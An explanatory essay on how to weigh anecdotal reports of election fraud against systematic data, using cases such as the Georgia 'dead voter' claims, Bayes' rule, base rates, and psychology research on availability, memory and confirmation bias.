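# Weighing anecdotal reports of election fraud against systematic data

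## What a report of a voting irregularity does and does not say

Reports of voting irregularities are accounts of something that looked wrong in an election, such as a machine that seemed to record the wrong choice or a dead neighbor listed as having voted. They follow almost every contested election, and many readers conclude from them that the result was false. Election officials, courts and political scientists have to decide how much weight to give them. This is usually difficult because a report describes one incident, while the argument is about a whole election. Most of the evidence on how to deal with this problem comes from the United States, which has the richest data.

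On November 11, 2020, eight days after the US presidential election, Donald Trump's campaign announced that someone in Georgia had voted in the name of James Blalock Jr., a retired postal worker who had died in 2006. The campaign's news release included his obituary. The television host Tucker Carlson then told viewers that Blalock "was still mailing things" fourteen years after his death (KGW, 2020).

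Georgia's records did show a vote by a James Blalock Jr., but his widow had cast it. Agnes Blalock, reportedly in her nineties, had voted as Mrs. James Blalock Jr. since at least 1992, and the state's database leaves out titles such as Mrs. or Dr. County officials told the couple apart by gender, which the database does include, and had canceled the husband's registration a few months after he died. The Covington News gives the full explanation in *Covington widow says attention from Trump campaign claim making her rethink voting* (2020). Carlson apologized the day after his broadcast.

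### Three claims in one report

People took the Blalock report to support three claims. The oddity claim is that something strange happened, in this case that a vote was recorded under a dead man's name. The fraud claim is that somebody did this illegally and on purpose. The outcome claim, which is often unstated, is that there was enough fraud to change who won.

A report cannot reveal fraud unless the odd thing it describes really happened, and fraud cannot change an outcome unless it occurred. So the fraud claim can never be more probable than the oddity claim, nor the outcome claim more probable than the fraud claim. Moving from each claim to the next requires additional evidence. In the Blalock case, the oddity claim was true, since anyone who looked up the record would have seen what the campaign saw, but the fraud claim was false.

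Investigators established more in other Georgia cases. Those who checked dozens of allegations about dead voters found almost all of the voters alive, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that they also found four absentee ballots that relatives had returned for people who had died. In Augusta, the signature on a dead man's ballot envelope matched his mother's handwriting. In Trion, a widow said that her husband had signed his ballot before he died, which investigators ruled out because officials had not issued the ballot until after his death. A fraud claim needs evidence like handwriting and dates, which bear on who did it and what that person knew. Even with such evidence, intent can remain unclear. The lawyer for a 74-year-old widow in Canton said she had simply carried out her husband's wishes and now realized that she should not have.

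Whether fraud changed the outcome depends on how many illegal votes were cast and for whom. Trump alleged that 5,000 dead people had voted in Georgia, a state he lost by about 12,000 votes. Even if all 5,000 votes had been real and had gone to Joe Biden, Trump would still have lost by about 7,000 without them. The husband in Canton had planned to vote Republican, so if his widow carried out his wishes, that illegal ballot went to the losing side.

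### Irregularity, fraud and data

An irregularity is any departure from correct election procedure, whether the cause is a mistake, a malfunction or intent. The word covers a lot. Vickery and Shein (2012), in *Assessing Electoral Fraud in New Democracies*, treat it as a catch-all that takes in even bad weather that forces a polling station to close. (Mrs. Blalock's vote was not even an irregularity. She voted lawfully, and only the database entry was misleading.)

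Intent separates fraud from other irregularities. Vickery and Shein illustrate this with the indelible ink that some countries put on voters' fingers to prevent double voting. Officials who deliberately leave the ink out of certain precincts' kits so that one party's supporters can vote again have probably committed fraud. Badly trained officials who forget to apply it may leave the same opening for abuse, but through negligence. American federal law makes a similar distinction. The Department of Justice's handbook *Federal Prosecution of Election Offenses* (2017) defines election fraud as conduct intended to corrupt the handling of ballots, the certification of results or the registration of voters, and it does not count officials' negligent mistakes as federal crimes.

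The Justice Department's definition covers two kinds of fraud that are better kept apart. Voter fraud is a knowingly illegal act by a voter, such as voting twice or voting while ineligible. Election fraud, in the narrower sense, is deliberate corruption of an election by officials, campaigns or others. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction and gives as examples of election fraud an official who manipulates vote totals and a campaign operative who manipulates voters' absentee ballots. A voter who cheats usually adds a vote or two, but an official who alters a total can add thousands. A single well-founded report of election fraud may therefore bear on the outcome claim, while a single case of voter fraud almost never does.

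An anecdotal report is an account of one incident, such as a witness statement, a video or a post, that was not collected under a sampling plan. Systematic data are records collected by a fixed rule, from either a whole population or a random sample of it. For example, Goel and colleagues used a national file of some 126 million vote records to estimate that about one vote in 4,000 in 2012 was a double vote. They warned that the true rate could be much lower, because clerical errors in 1.3% of the records would explain every apparent double vote.

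Systematic data can contain errors, and a lone witness may well be right. But when ballots are checked by a fixed rule, we also know how many were checked, so finding four bad ballots out of 5 million gives a rate for the election. If somebody just happened to hear about four bad ballots, those could be all there were or a small fraction of the total.

A list of suspect voters can look like systematic data when it is not. After the November 2026 midterms, a member of the election board in Forsyth County, Georgia, questioned the eligibility of 69 voters using a data tool built by an activist, and presented four of them as dead. Clark, Blau and Harris (2026) established in *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead* that all four were alive, and the board rejected the challenge. According to Raw Story's *Republican official's fraud hunt unravels as 'dead' voters all turn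 up alive* (2026), the obituaries did not match the voters' records, and 38 of the 69 names had drawn suspicion because the voter had registered under a first initial. A tool of this kind applies a rule to a whole roll, but it only produces data about matching names, so someone still has to check whether any of the voters it flags is dead.

### How officials issue, count and check a ballot

States run American elections, so the details differ, but the main steps are similar. An official finds the voter's name on the roll and issues a ballot, either at a polling place or by mail. About 158 million people voted in the 2024 general election, according to the *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) from the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that surveys election offices. More than two-thirds of them voted in person and about 30% by mail,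 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS)*. Officials tabulate the ballots and publish unofficial results. They then conduct a canvass, comparing the number of voters with the number of ballots, resolving any gap, and reviewing the eligibility of every ballot and the paperwork that tracks who handled it. The EAC's *Guide to the Canvass* describes that review. Most states also audit the totals before they certify the result. In over 98% of jurisdictions, the voting equipment marks a paper ballot or an auditable paper record, so there is usually a physical record to check.

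Some lawful steps look suspicious to people who don't know the rules. Counting can take days, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a Mississippi law that lets officials count mail ballots that arrive after Election Day with a timely postmark (Ohio State University, *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots*, 2026). A witness who sees Mississippi election workers opening late envelopes may be watching them follow the law. A ballot from someone who has died can also have an innocent explanation. WSB-TV reported that a Georgia veteran mailed his ballot for the 2020 primaries and died about a month later.

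### How far one report should move an opinion

Probability theory has a rule for updating a belief when new evidence comes in. It is called Bayes' rule, and its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds express a probability as a comparison, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. The prior odds are the odds of a claim before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. For a report of an irregularity, the natural starting point for the prior is the base rate, meaning how common fraud is among all irregularities of that kind. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence as how many times more probable the report is if fraud took place than if the cause was innocent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

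As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 1,000 odd incidents is fraud, and that a certain kind of report is 5 times as likely when there is fraud as when the cause is innocent. The prior odds of fraud are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 5 gives posterior odds of 5 to 999, a probability of 5 in 1,004, or about 0.5%.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 odd incidents are fraud and the rest are innocent, and that half of the frauds and a tenth of the innocent incidents produce this kind of report. That makes 50 reports of real fraud and 9,990 reports of innocent incidents, so 50 out of 10,040 reports are right. A fraud is five times as likely as an innocent incident to produce the report, and people who ignore the base rate, a habit psychologists call base-rate neglect, tend to take this to mean that the report is probably true. It would be probably true (83%) if half of all odd incidents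 were fraud.

The answer depends heavily on both inputs, as the following figures show. Each cell gives the probability of fraud after the report.

| Share of such incidents that are fraud | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 50 | Likelihood ratio 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 34% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 85% | 98% |

Which row applies is a factual question on which people can reasonably disagree. The example's 1 in 1,000 is probably too low for some kinds of allegation. Georgia investigators, for instance, confirmed four dead-voter ballots out of dozens of allegations, which is nearer to the bottom row. According to the Justice Department's handbook, fraud is most likely where closely matched factions compete for an office that matters, often a local one that controls jobs and contracts. A report from such a place deserves a higher prior than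 the same report from a county where one party always wins easily. Any low base rate may also be an underestimate, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, because people who cheat well may never be caught, and prosecutions happen only where somebody has made an allegation or opened an investigation. This is a good reason to treat the base rate as a range, but not to ignore it.

### Why an accurate report can be weak evidence

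A report can be sincere and correct in every detail and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. In October 2026 Stella Parton, Dolly Parton's sister, said that a touchscreen machine in Nashville had recorded her choice wrongly three times. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*, reported that Tennessee officials thought she had most likely kept touching the wrong part of the screen and had found no evidence of deliberate switching. She may have described exactly what she saw, but a voter whose finger lands slightly off sees the same thing as a voter whose machine is rigged. The ratio could even be below 1, since a person who rigged a machine to steal votes would have little reason to show the voter the wrong name. Democratic and Republican voters have both made this complaint, which fits a badly calibrated screen better than a plot in favor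 of one party.

The way a report reaches the public can further weaken it as evidence. The Trump campaign found James Blalock by looking for suspicious cases in a state where about 5 million people had voted, not by checking one ballot at random. If, for illustration, an innocent quirk such as a missing title put a dead person's name beside one vote in every million, a thorough search of Georgia would turn up about five such names without any fraud. The campaign named four. A case like Blalock's would turn up whether the election was honest or stolen, so finding one is almost no evidence of which took place.

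Reports are still useful. In the first example, the report raised the odds of fraud fivefold, which is often reason enough to look when the records still exist. Further evidence can raise the odds more, because likelihood ratios multiply. If an investigator follows up that report and finds a handwriting match 200 times as likely under fraud as under an innocent cause, the combined ratio is 1,000 and the chance of fraud rises from 0.5% to about 50%. The multiplication works only when the new evidence is independent of the old, so a thousand people sharing one video add no evidence beyond the video itself. A witness can also notice something that no routine check would have looked for, which is how some real frauds have come to light.

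The first step is to check what the witness or the video shows, and the second is to allow for the base rate of fraud among incidents of that kind. The next is to estimate how many illegal votes there were, including undetected ones, and compare that number with the margin, the difference in votes between the winner and the runner-up. The last step is to test the totals themselves by auditing the paper ballots and looking for the statistical traces that large-scale fraud would leave.

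## Why vivid reports make fraud seem more common

Most people judge how common election fraud is from the reports that happen to reach them, and their impression can be badly wrong even if every report is accurate. One reason is that the public sees a small and very unrepresentative selection of what happened. Another is that people remember stories much better than the figures that would put them in proportion.

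### How many alarming reports a clean election would produce

A national election gives an enormous number of people the chance to see something odd. Suppose that nobody cheats, but that 1 voter in 100,000 still comes across something alarming, such as a signature already in the poll book beside her own name, because a neighbor signed on the wrong line. The expected number of reports is the number of voters times the chance that each of them has something to report:

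100,000,000 voters × 1/100,000 = 1,000 reports

If 1 in 100,000 voters sincerely but mistakenly reported fraud, an election with 100 million voters and no fraud would produce 1,000 alarming reports. That rate is a guess. At 1 in 10,000 there would be 10,000 reports, and at 1 in a million there would still be 100, which is probably more than most people ever read about one election. With the 158 million voters of 2024, each figure would be more than 50% higher. Poll workers, party observers and people who search the rolls for oddities, as the Trump campaign did in Georgia, may also find things that look like fraud.

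If a clean election is expected to produce 1,000 reports of fraud and real fraud adds 50 more, even someone who collected every report in the country would struggle to notice the increase. Chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a total of 1,050 would be only mildly surprising in a clean election. The collector would also have to know how many reports to expect from a clean election to within a few percent, and nobody knows that number so precisely.

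Members of the public never see the total number of reports. Someone who reads ten alarming stories in a week would probably have read about ten whether fraud was common or rare, because the number depends mostly on how much she reads and on what editors and friends pass on. Having seen ten stories therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is weak evidence of how common fraud is, though any one of the stories may still be good evidence on its own merits.

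People and news outlets then spread the most striking cases more widely than the rest. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 incidents have an obvious innocent explanation and the other 100 look like theft. If 1 in 100 of the easily explained incidents circulates widely, and half of the theft-like ones do, the public sees 9 of the first kind and 50 of the second. Theft-like incidents are then 10% of what happened but about 85% of what the public sees, even if nobody lies or intends to distort the picture.

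People seem to be bad at correcting for this. According to *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases*, people judge the world from samples skewed by what is nearby, what stands out and what they are attending to, and they lack the ability to understand and control for the skew, so it carries over into their judgments. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, summarized in Read the Sequences' *Availability*, participants thought that homicide killed more people than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. They also thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. An obvious explanation is that people talk more about murders.

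### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

People rarely have a count to go on when they estimate how common something is. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge by how easily examples come to mind. Someone estimating the local divorce rate, for instance, may think of divorced acquaintances. Tversky and Kahneman called this mental shortcut the availability heuristic.

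One of their experiments used recorded lists of 39 well-known people. Two lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, such as William Fulbright. The other two had 19 very famous men, such as Richard Nixon, and 20 less famous women, such as Lana Turner. After hearing a list, some listeners wrote down all the names they could remember, while others judged whether it had more men or more women.

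The listeners who wrote down names recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Of the 99 who compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. This is about what one would expect if they were going by recall, since famous names made up 49% of each list but about 59% of the names the first group recalled.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a clinician judging whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. Patients who attempted suicide come to mind first because the attempts were dramatic, so the clinician may overlook the many depressed patients who never made one. Suspicious ballots are likewise easier to remember than the millions of uneventful votes around them, so a person estimating how often voters cheat draws mostly on the exceptions.

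They also argued that people judge a one-off event by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it, and that they usually consider only the simplest stories. This may especially mislead people judging election oddities, because the fraudulent explanation is often the simpler one. In the Blalock case, it is much easier to imagine a thief filling in a dead man's ballot than to think of the true explanation, which was that a widow had voted under her married name.

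A story can sway people even when they are told that it is unusual. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett tested this in 1980 with a story about a person who abused the welfare system. They told some readers that this person was typical of welfare recipients and others that the person was atypical. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, a control group was told nothing either way. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that the story worsened attitudes toward welfare whether readers were told the person was typical or atypical. Those who were told the case was atypical had little reason to draw conclusions from it about other recipients, but they did so anyway. The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that readers would have given a higher figure for the share of recipients who cheat.

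### What people remember a day later

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) compared how long stories and statistics affect people's beliefs. They told online participants about three imaginary products, each with a number of positive and negative reviews, and asked for the chance that a randomly selected review was positive. Accurate answers improved a participant's chance of a $30 bonus. Participants knew that the number of positive reviews had been drawn at random, with every number equally likely, so the right starting estimate was 50%.

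Each participant saw a statistic about one product, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another product, they saw one randomly selected review with a story, such as one about a customer named Justin who got stale-looking fish from a rude waiter. They saw nothing more about the remaining product. Participants gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, when the researchers also asked what they remembered. The final sample was 985 people. The table shows how far estimates moved from 50% in the direction of the evidence.

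| Information | Shift immediately | Shift after one day | Correctly recalled its type and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% in a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32%.

The immediate estimates were about right. By Bayes' rule, the statistics should have shifted estimates by an average of 22.0 points and the stories by 18.7, counting only the one review in each story. People with the statistic in front of them gave it slightly more weight than the story. By the next day the order had reversed, and a single review shifted estimates more than twice as much as a summary of several.

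Most of the gap between stories and statistics seems to have come from forgetting. A day later, only 7% of participants could recall the exact statistic, while 45% mentioned details from the story without being prompted. Among people who remembered the type and direction of what they had seen, there was almost no gap. Graeber and colleagues think statistics are easy to forget because they resemble one another. When they increased the number of products from one to three and then to six, the gap grew. Any one number seems hard to remember in the weeks after an election, when people see turnout figures, margins, recount totals and rejection rates.

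Participants remembered even neutral stories better than statistics. They correctly recalled 49% of stories written in a neutral tone, 61% of stories whose details matched the rating, and 27% of statistics. Concrete detail of any sort seems to help people retrieve a memory, so they may remember even a fairly boring account of a jammed scanner longer than the number of scanners that jammed.

### What is left after a story has been disproved

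The Blalock claim lasted a day on television before Tucker Carlson apologized. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) tested whether a correction returns people to the beliefs they held before hearing a false story. The study had 1,500 participants and was designed so that any effect remaining after the correction had to be an error.

Participants judged four hypothetical companies, each with an unknown share of positive evaluations from analysts. As before, every share was equally likely, so the starting estimate was 50%. For each company they saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad. Two verdicts came alone, and the other two came with a short story in which the analyst praised or criticized something like the leadership team. Participants knew that each verdict had an even chance of being about another company. They gave an estimate, learned whether the verdict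 was relevant, and gave a second estimate. Anyone who learned that the verdict was about a different company should have gone back to 50%.

After an irrelevant verdict without a story, estimates stayed 1.3 points from 50% in the direction of the verdict. When the verdict came with a story, they stayed 4.2 points away. The shift with a story was larger when an animated analyst read the text on video (5.2 points) than when participants read it themselves (3.3 points), but the extra effect of adding a story did not differ significantly between video and text.

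Inattention is unlikely to explain the effect. In one follow-up, participants had to confirm that they had read the notice of irrelevance, and 99.3% did so every time, yet the stories still had an effect of 4.3 points, while the bare verdicts had none. In another, participants learned that the information was irrelevant before they saw it, and the stories had an effect of 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the bare verdicts. A warning label on a false story, even one that comes first, may therefore not fully protect the reader. The same concern applies to real footage from another place or year that people pass off as election fraud.

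Musolff and colleagues propose that a story prompts people to imagine the company, which brings similar companies to mind and shifts their expectations before they reason about the evidence. On their account, people who learn that the evidence is irrelevant can discount it but cannot undo the shift. Two of their results fit this explanation. Neutral stories, which should not shift expectations in either direction, had no significantly larger lasting effect than bare verdicts. And when participants described the company aloud after the correction, their tone of voice followed the direction of the discarded story about twice as strongly as it followed a discarded verdict.

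People were also more confident in their estimates after a false story than after a false verdict, even though those estimates were less accurate. About a third of the average effect came from participants who said the story had not influenced them, so people can't reliably tell whether a debunked video still affects their judgment.

Corrections are still worth making, because they do reduce belief in false claims about elections. In January 2021 Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, surveyed 3,847 Americans and gave a randomly chosen half of them a shortened Associated Press fact-check of five of Trump's fraud claims. Those who read it rated three false statements, including the claim that dead people had cast thousands of votes, 0.20 points lower on a four-point scale than the other participants did. This improvement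 was modest, and the researchers measured it right after people had read the article, when its figures and reasons were still fresh in their minds.

### From products and companies to elections

The two experiments on stories used imaginary restaurants and companies, so participants had no political stake in them and no long-held opinions about them. Partisan loyalty affects how people read a report of fraud, and it could make the effects of stories larger or smaller than they were in the laboratory. The experiments make it plausible that people forget figures faster than stories and that stories still influence people after being disproved, but they don't measure how much either effect adds to belief in election fraud.

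Participants also began at 50%, whereas fraudulent ballots are rare. Moving from 50% to 54.2% multiplies the odds by about 1.18. If a debunked story multiplied the odds by the same amount for someone who believed that 1 ballot in 1,000 was fraudulent, her estimate would rise to about 1.2 in 1,000, a negligible change. If it instead added 4.2 percentage points, her estimate would rise to 43 in 1,000, and she would believe fraud was widespread. The experiment doesn't show which is closer to how people revise their beliefs about rare events.

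The effect of repetition is also unknown. Each participant saw one analyst's verdict per company, but a person who follows a disputed election may see the same kind of story many times. If the effects of those stories add up, a 4-point error from a bland story about an invented company could considerably understate the problem. The effects might also level off after the first story or two.

Even the effect of a story had faded by a third after one day, but beliefs about election fraud last for years, so something besides the memory of a particular story must sustain them. Lavigne and colleagues surveyed Americans between 2020 and 2023 about how many cases of six kinds of fraud had occurred. They compared answers of hundreds of cases or fewer with answers of thousands or more. On five of the six questions, more than 75% of respondents stayed in the same category from before the 2020 election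 to after it, and that share rose to 85% or more in later surveys.

### The case against vividness

Many psychologists have doubted that vivid information is especially persuasive. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all." Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, noted that vividness often had no effect on judgments and could move them in either direction. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, reported that when people came across a message incidentally, and so had little reason to attend to it, the vivid version was less memorable and less persuasive than the plain one. Colorful language and provocative metaphors seemed to interfere with the message. Someone who scrolls past a fraud video is arguably in the same position.

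*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), a more recent meta-analysis of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, found that vivid messages did change attitudes more than plain ones, by 0.31 standard deviations. The average person who received the vivid message was therefore more persuaded than about 62% of those who received the plain one. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a nonsignificant result without the underlying figures.

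An effect of that size is real but could easily be lost among everything else that shapes an opinion about an election. It also fits the results on memory fairly well. In Graeber and colleagues' experiment, statistics were slightly more influential at first and stories had the advantage by the next day, so an experiment that tested people only immediately would not have detected the stories' advantage.

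The argument about selection holds even if the psychological claims about vividness are wrong. A reader who remembered everything and gave stories and statistics the right weight would still overestimate fraud if she treated the reports that reached her as a representative sample of what had happened. Selection seems to be the more important of the two problems.

### When ease of recall is a fair guide

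Tversky and Kahneman thought it was often reasonable to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, because common things are usually easier to remember than rare ones. In one of their experiments, people heard pairs of personality traits between one and four times each and then judged how often each pair had appeared. Their judgments were generally accurate, with a slight bias toward pairs that seemed to belong together, such as "selfish" and "greedy."

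The shortcut works best when people have seen the cases themselves and nobody chose which cases they saw. A clerk who has opened mail ballots for ten years can probably say whether missing signatures are more common than missing dates, because she has seen each about as often as it occurs. Her memory of stories about other counties is much less useful, since those counties' uneventful days never made the news.

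Fraud by individual voters is also too rare for personal experience to help much. Suppose a poll worker has checked in 3,000 voters without seeing anyone impersonate another voter, and would have noticed if someone had. She can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but she can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. Among 100 million voters, the first rate would mean 10,000 impersonated voters and the second only 100. People who say they have worked at the polls for years and never seen fraud are offering weak evidence too.

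Relying on what comes easily to mind can also make people underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman cited a study of people who managed land on flood plains, who seemed not to worry about losses larger than those from recent floods they had lived through. People may similarly underestimate fraud that produces no striking scene, such as a campaign worker quietly altering absentee ballots at home, while they tend to overestimate the kinds of cheating that a bystander can film.

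### How much fraud coverage people actually see

The best measurements of online reading suggest that Americans' belief in widespread fraud has a more complicated explanation than heavy exposure to stories about it. Lavigne and colleagues obtained the web-browsing records of 1,596 Americans who had agreed to share them with the polling company YouGov, covering September 2020 to January 2021. They used a language model, GPT-5, to identify articles that mentioned election fraud.

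About half of the participants had not opened any such articles. The median was 2 articles for Biden supporters and 0 for Trump supporters, but the averages were 33 and 18 because a small number of people opened dozens or hundreds. At the 90th percentile, Biden supporters had opened 91 and Trump supporters 38.

These numbers don't fit well with the simplest version of the availability argument, that people think fraud is common because they have many examples in mind. Trump supporters were more likely to believe that fraud was widespread, but they opened fewer articles about it. In 2020, 73% of the views were of articles that questioned the claims of widespread fraud at least minimally, so reading more coverage didn't necessarily encourage people to believe them.

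Browsing records leave out social media, mobile apps and television, where much of the striking material circulates. Someone with no fraud articles in her browser history may have watched twenty clips about fraud on her phone. Measured exposure through web articles was modest for most people and very heavy for a few. For the heavy readers, 91 articles do not amount to 91 incidents, since many outlets cover the same few claims.

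### Asking for the denominator

The most useful question to ask about a striking report is how many opportunities there were for something like it to happen. That number is the denominator needed to calculate a rate. For the four Georgia ballots that relatives returned for dead voters, it is about 5 million.

A fraud rate can mislead nearly as much as a story if it doesn't note whether the numerator is a minimum or a maximum. Georgia's count of 4 is a minimum, because investigators followed up allegations and did not check every ballot. Goel and colleagues' figure for double voting is closer to a maximum.

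Writing the figure down beside the story, in the same note or message to a friend, can keep it from being forgotten. In Graeber and colleagues' experiment, people used statistics well while they could see them but had forgotten them by the next day. In another of their experiments, participants who saw a statistic and then imagined a typical review to go with it retained more of its effect a day later, although the exercise didn't change their first estimates. The election equivalent might be imagining an ordinary voter who signs the poll book, feeds a ballot into the scanner and goes home, though nobody has tested that version.

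People who post lists of suspicious ballots often don't say how many ballots they checked, so the rate has no denominator. The note should then read "4 found, number checked unknown," with the rate left blank until someone supplies that number.

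## How prior beliefs shape the reading of a report

Two people can read the same report of fraud, see the same total number of ballots cast, and draw opposite conclusions because they started with different beliefs. Their conclusions often depend on whether their candidate won.

### Suspicion follows the losing side

After national elections, Pew Research Center asks voters how well officials ran the elections across the country. The table shows the share who answered at least somewhat well. Pew's 2020 figures appear in Good Faith Media's *Republican Voters Confidence In Election Integrity Soars Between 2020 and 2024* (2024), its 2024 figures in The Federalist's *Voter confidence is up because election integrity was back in 2024* (2024), and its 2026 figures in *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026).

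| Election | Winning side's voters | Losing side's voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94% (Democrats) | 21% (Republicans) | 73 points |
| 2024 | 93% (Republicans) | 84% (Democrats) | 9 points |
| 2026 midterms | 97% (Democrats) | 63% (Republicans) | 34 points |

The quality of election administration is very unlikely to have changed as much in six years as Republican voters' opinion of it did. Democratic voters' ratings moved less, but they also fell after a defeat and rose after a victory.

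Losing can't fully explain the gap in confidence between the winner's and loser's voters, which was eight times as large in 2020 as in 2024. Pew Research Center (2024) noted that the winner's voters usually express more confidence, but that the 2020 gap was particularly large. Trump contested his defeat in 2020, whereas Kamala Harris conceded the day after hers. Nussbaum (2026), in *Why do So Many People Believe the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election was Stolen?*, argues that people treat testimony from someone they trust as evidence, and that many of Trump's supporters therefore took his confident claims as evidence of fraud.

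Surveys that question the same people twice show changes in confidence most clearly. The nonprofit States United Democracy Center and YouGov interviewed 1,222 Americans just before and just after the 2026 midterms. In their *Survey*, the share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%.

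Some voters still distrust the count after their party wins. After the 2022 midterms, in which Republicans won the House, only 41% of Republican voters were confident in the national count of mail ballots, about the same as the 44% in 2026. Distrust can also exist before any result is known. *The 2020 presidential election and beliefs about fraud* (2021) used national surveys from 2012 to 2020 and reported that beliefs in election fraud were common, stable and only occasionally related to party.

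### Confirmation bias in searching, interpreting and remembering

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and remember evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, distinguishes it from how a lawyer deliberately builds a case, since people who show the bias usually don't notice it. They also show it on questions where they have no personal stake.

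Suppose a party observer reports that a worker at a counting center was filling in a ballot. The worker might have been stealing a vote, or she might have been copying a torn ballot onto a clean one so the scanner could read it, which is lawful in many places.

A supporter of the winner may not look for other cases of workers filling in ballots, but a supporter of the losing candidate might, and would probably find some. In experiments that Nickerson reviewed, people tended to test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. Such a search can't separate the two explanations, because clips of theft and clips of lawful copying look alike. It would be better to ask whether the county kept a log of copied ballots and whether the torn originals match the copies.

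Browsing records suggest that avoiding unwelcome stories matters more than seeking agreeable ones. Lavigne and colleagues found that, around the 2020 election, Biden supporters opened an average of 14.3 articles that challenged fraud claims with facts and evidence, while Trump supporters opened 3.5. Both groups read about the same amount of news overall. Most of the difference arose because Trump supporters read less about fraud claims and used outlets that challenged them less often. Within a given outlet, the two groups read fairly similar articles on fraud.

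A supporter of the losing side may consider how well the report fits theft but not how often an honest worker would be seen doing the same thing. A supporter of the winner may assume that the worker was copying a torn ballot without asking whether anyone checked. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which people watched the same videotape of a child taking a test. Those who believed she came from a wealthier background rated her work above grade level, and those who believed she came from a poorer one rated it below.

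Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the best-known experiment on interpretation, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half firmly in favor of capital punishment and half firmly against it. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the students saw a card with the result, then a description of the method with criticisms of it. They rated how convincing each study was on a scale from -8 to 8. On average, supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.4 and the other -1.8, while opponents gave the same studies -2.1 and 0.1.

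Details seem to have made the disagreement worse. After seeing only the results, both groups said their views had shifted toward each study's findings. After reading the methods and criticisms, supporters said that even the study against deterrence had strengthened their support, and opponents said that even the study for deterrence had strengthened their opposition. People apparently found it easier to dismiss a study once they had something in it to criticize. An election office that publishes a long explanation of ballot copying may have the same problem.

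The 1979 experiment doesn't establish that evidence drives opposing sides further apart, though many people have drawn that conclusion from it. Guess and Coppock (2020) gave the same materials to 118 people and got nearly the same results with the original analysis, but the 1979 design had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports of how much their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved toward the evidence they saw. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* similarly concluded that mixed evidence does polarize people, but infrequently. So someone can call a recount shoddy and still become a little less sure that the election was stolen.

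Memory can then widen the difference. In a study by Kuhn that Nickerson cites, people remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. A few months after the report about the counting center, the losing side's supporter may remember the worker and the pen but not the county's explanation. The winner's supporter may remember that somebody disproved the report, even if an official said only that it was probably nothing.

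### An experiment during the 2020 count

In *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election*, Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2023) asked whether people who suspect fraud after their candidate loses reason badly or reason well from mistaken beliefs. They surveyed 1,642 Americans on November 4, 2020, while officials in six key states were still counting votes.

In the study described in Dartmouth's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems*, participants said which candidate they wanted to win and how strongly. They also estimated how likely he was to win a vote free of fraud, and how likely fraud was to affect the outcome. The researchers then showed each participant one of two maps, chosen at random, in which either Biden or Trump had won the remaining states and the presidency, and asked the questions about fraud again.

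Democrats and Republicans both became more suspicious of fraud when a hypothetical election map showed their candidate losing, and less suspicious when it showed him winning. The change was larger among participants with stronger preferences. About a third of the participants attributed a hypothetical defeat almost entirely to fraud.

A model that didn't include participants' wishes could predict this pattern, even though it looks like wishful thinking. The model applied Bayes' rule to three beliefs participants held before seeing the map: how likely fraud was, who would win the true vote, and which side would benefit from fraud. It predicted the changes better than models in which people shift toward whatever they want to be true, and better than models that left out some of these beliefs.

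### How a confident voter can reason her way to fraud

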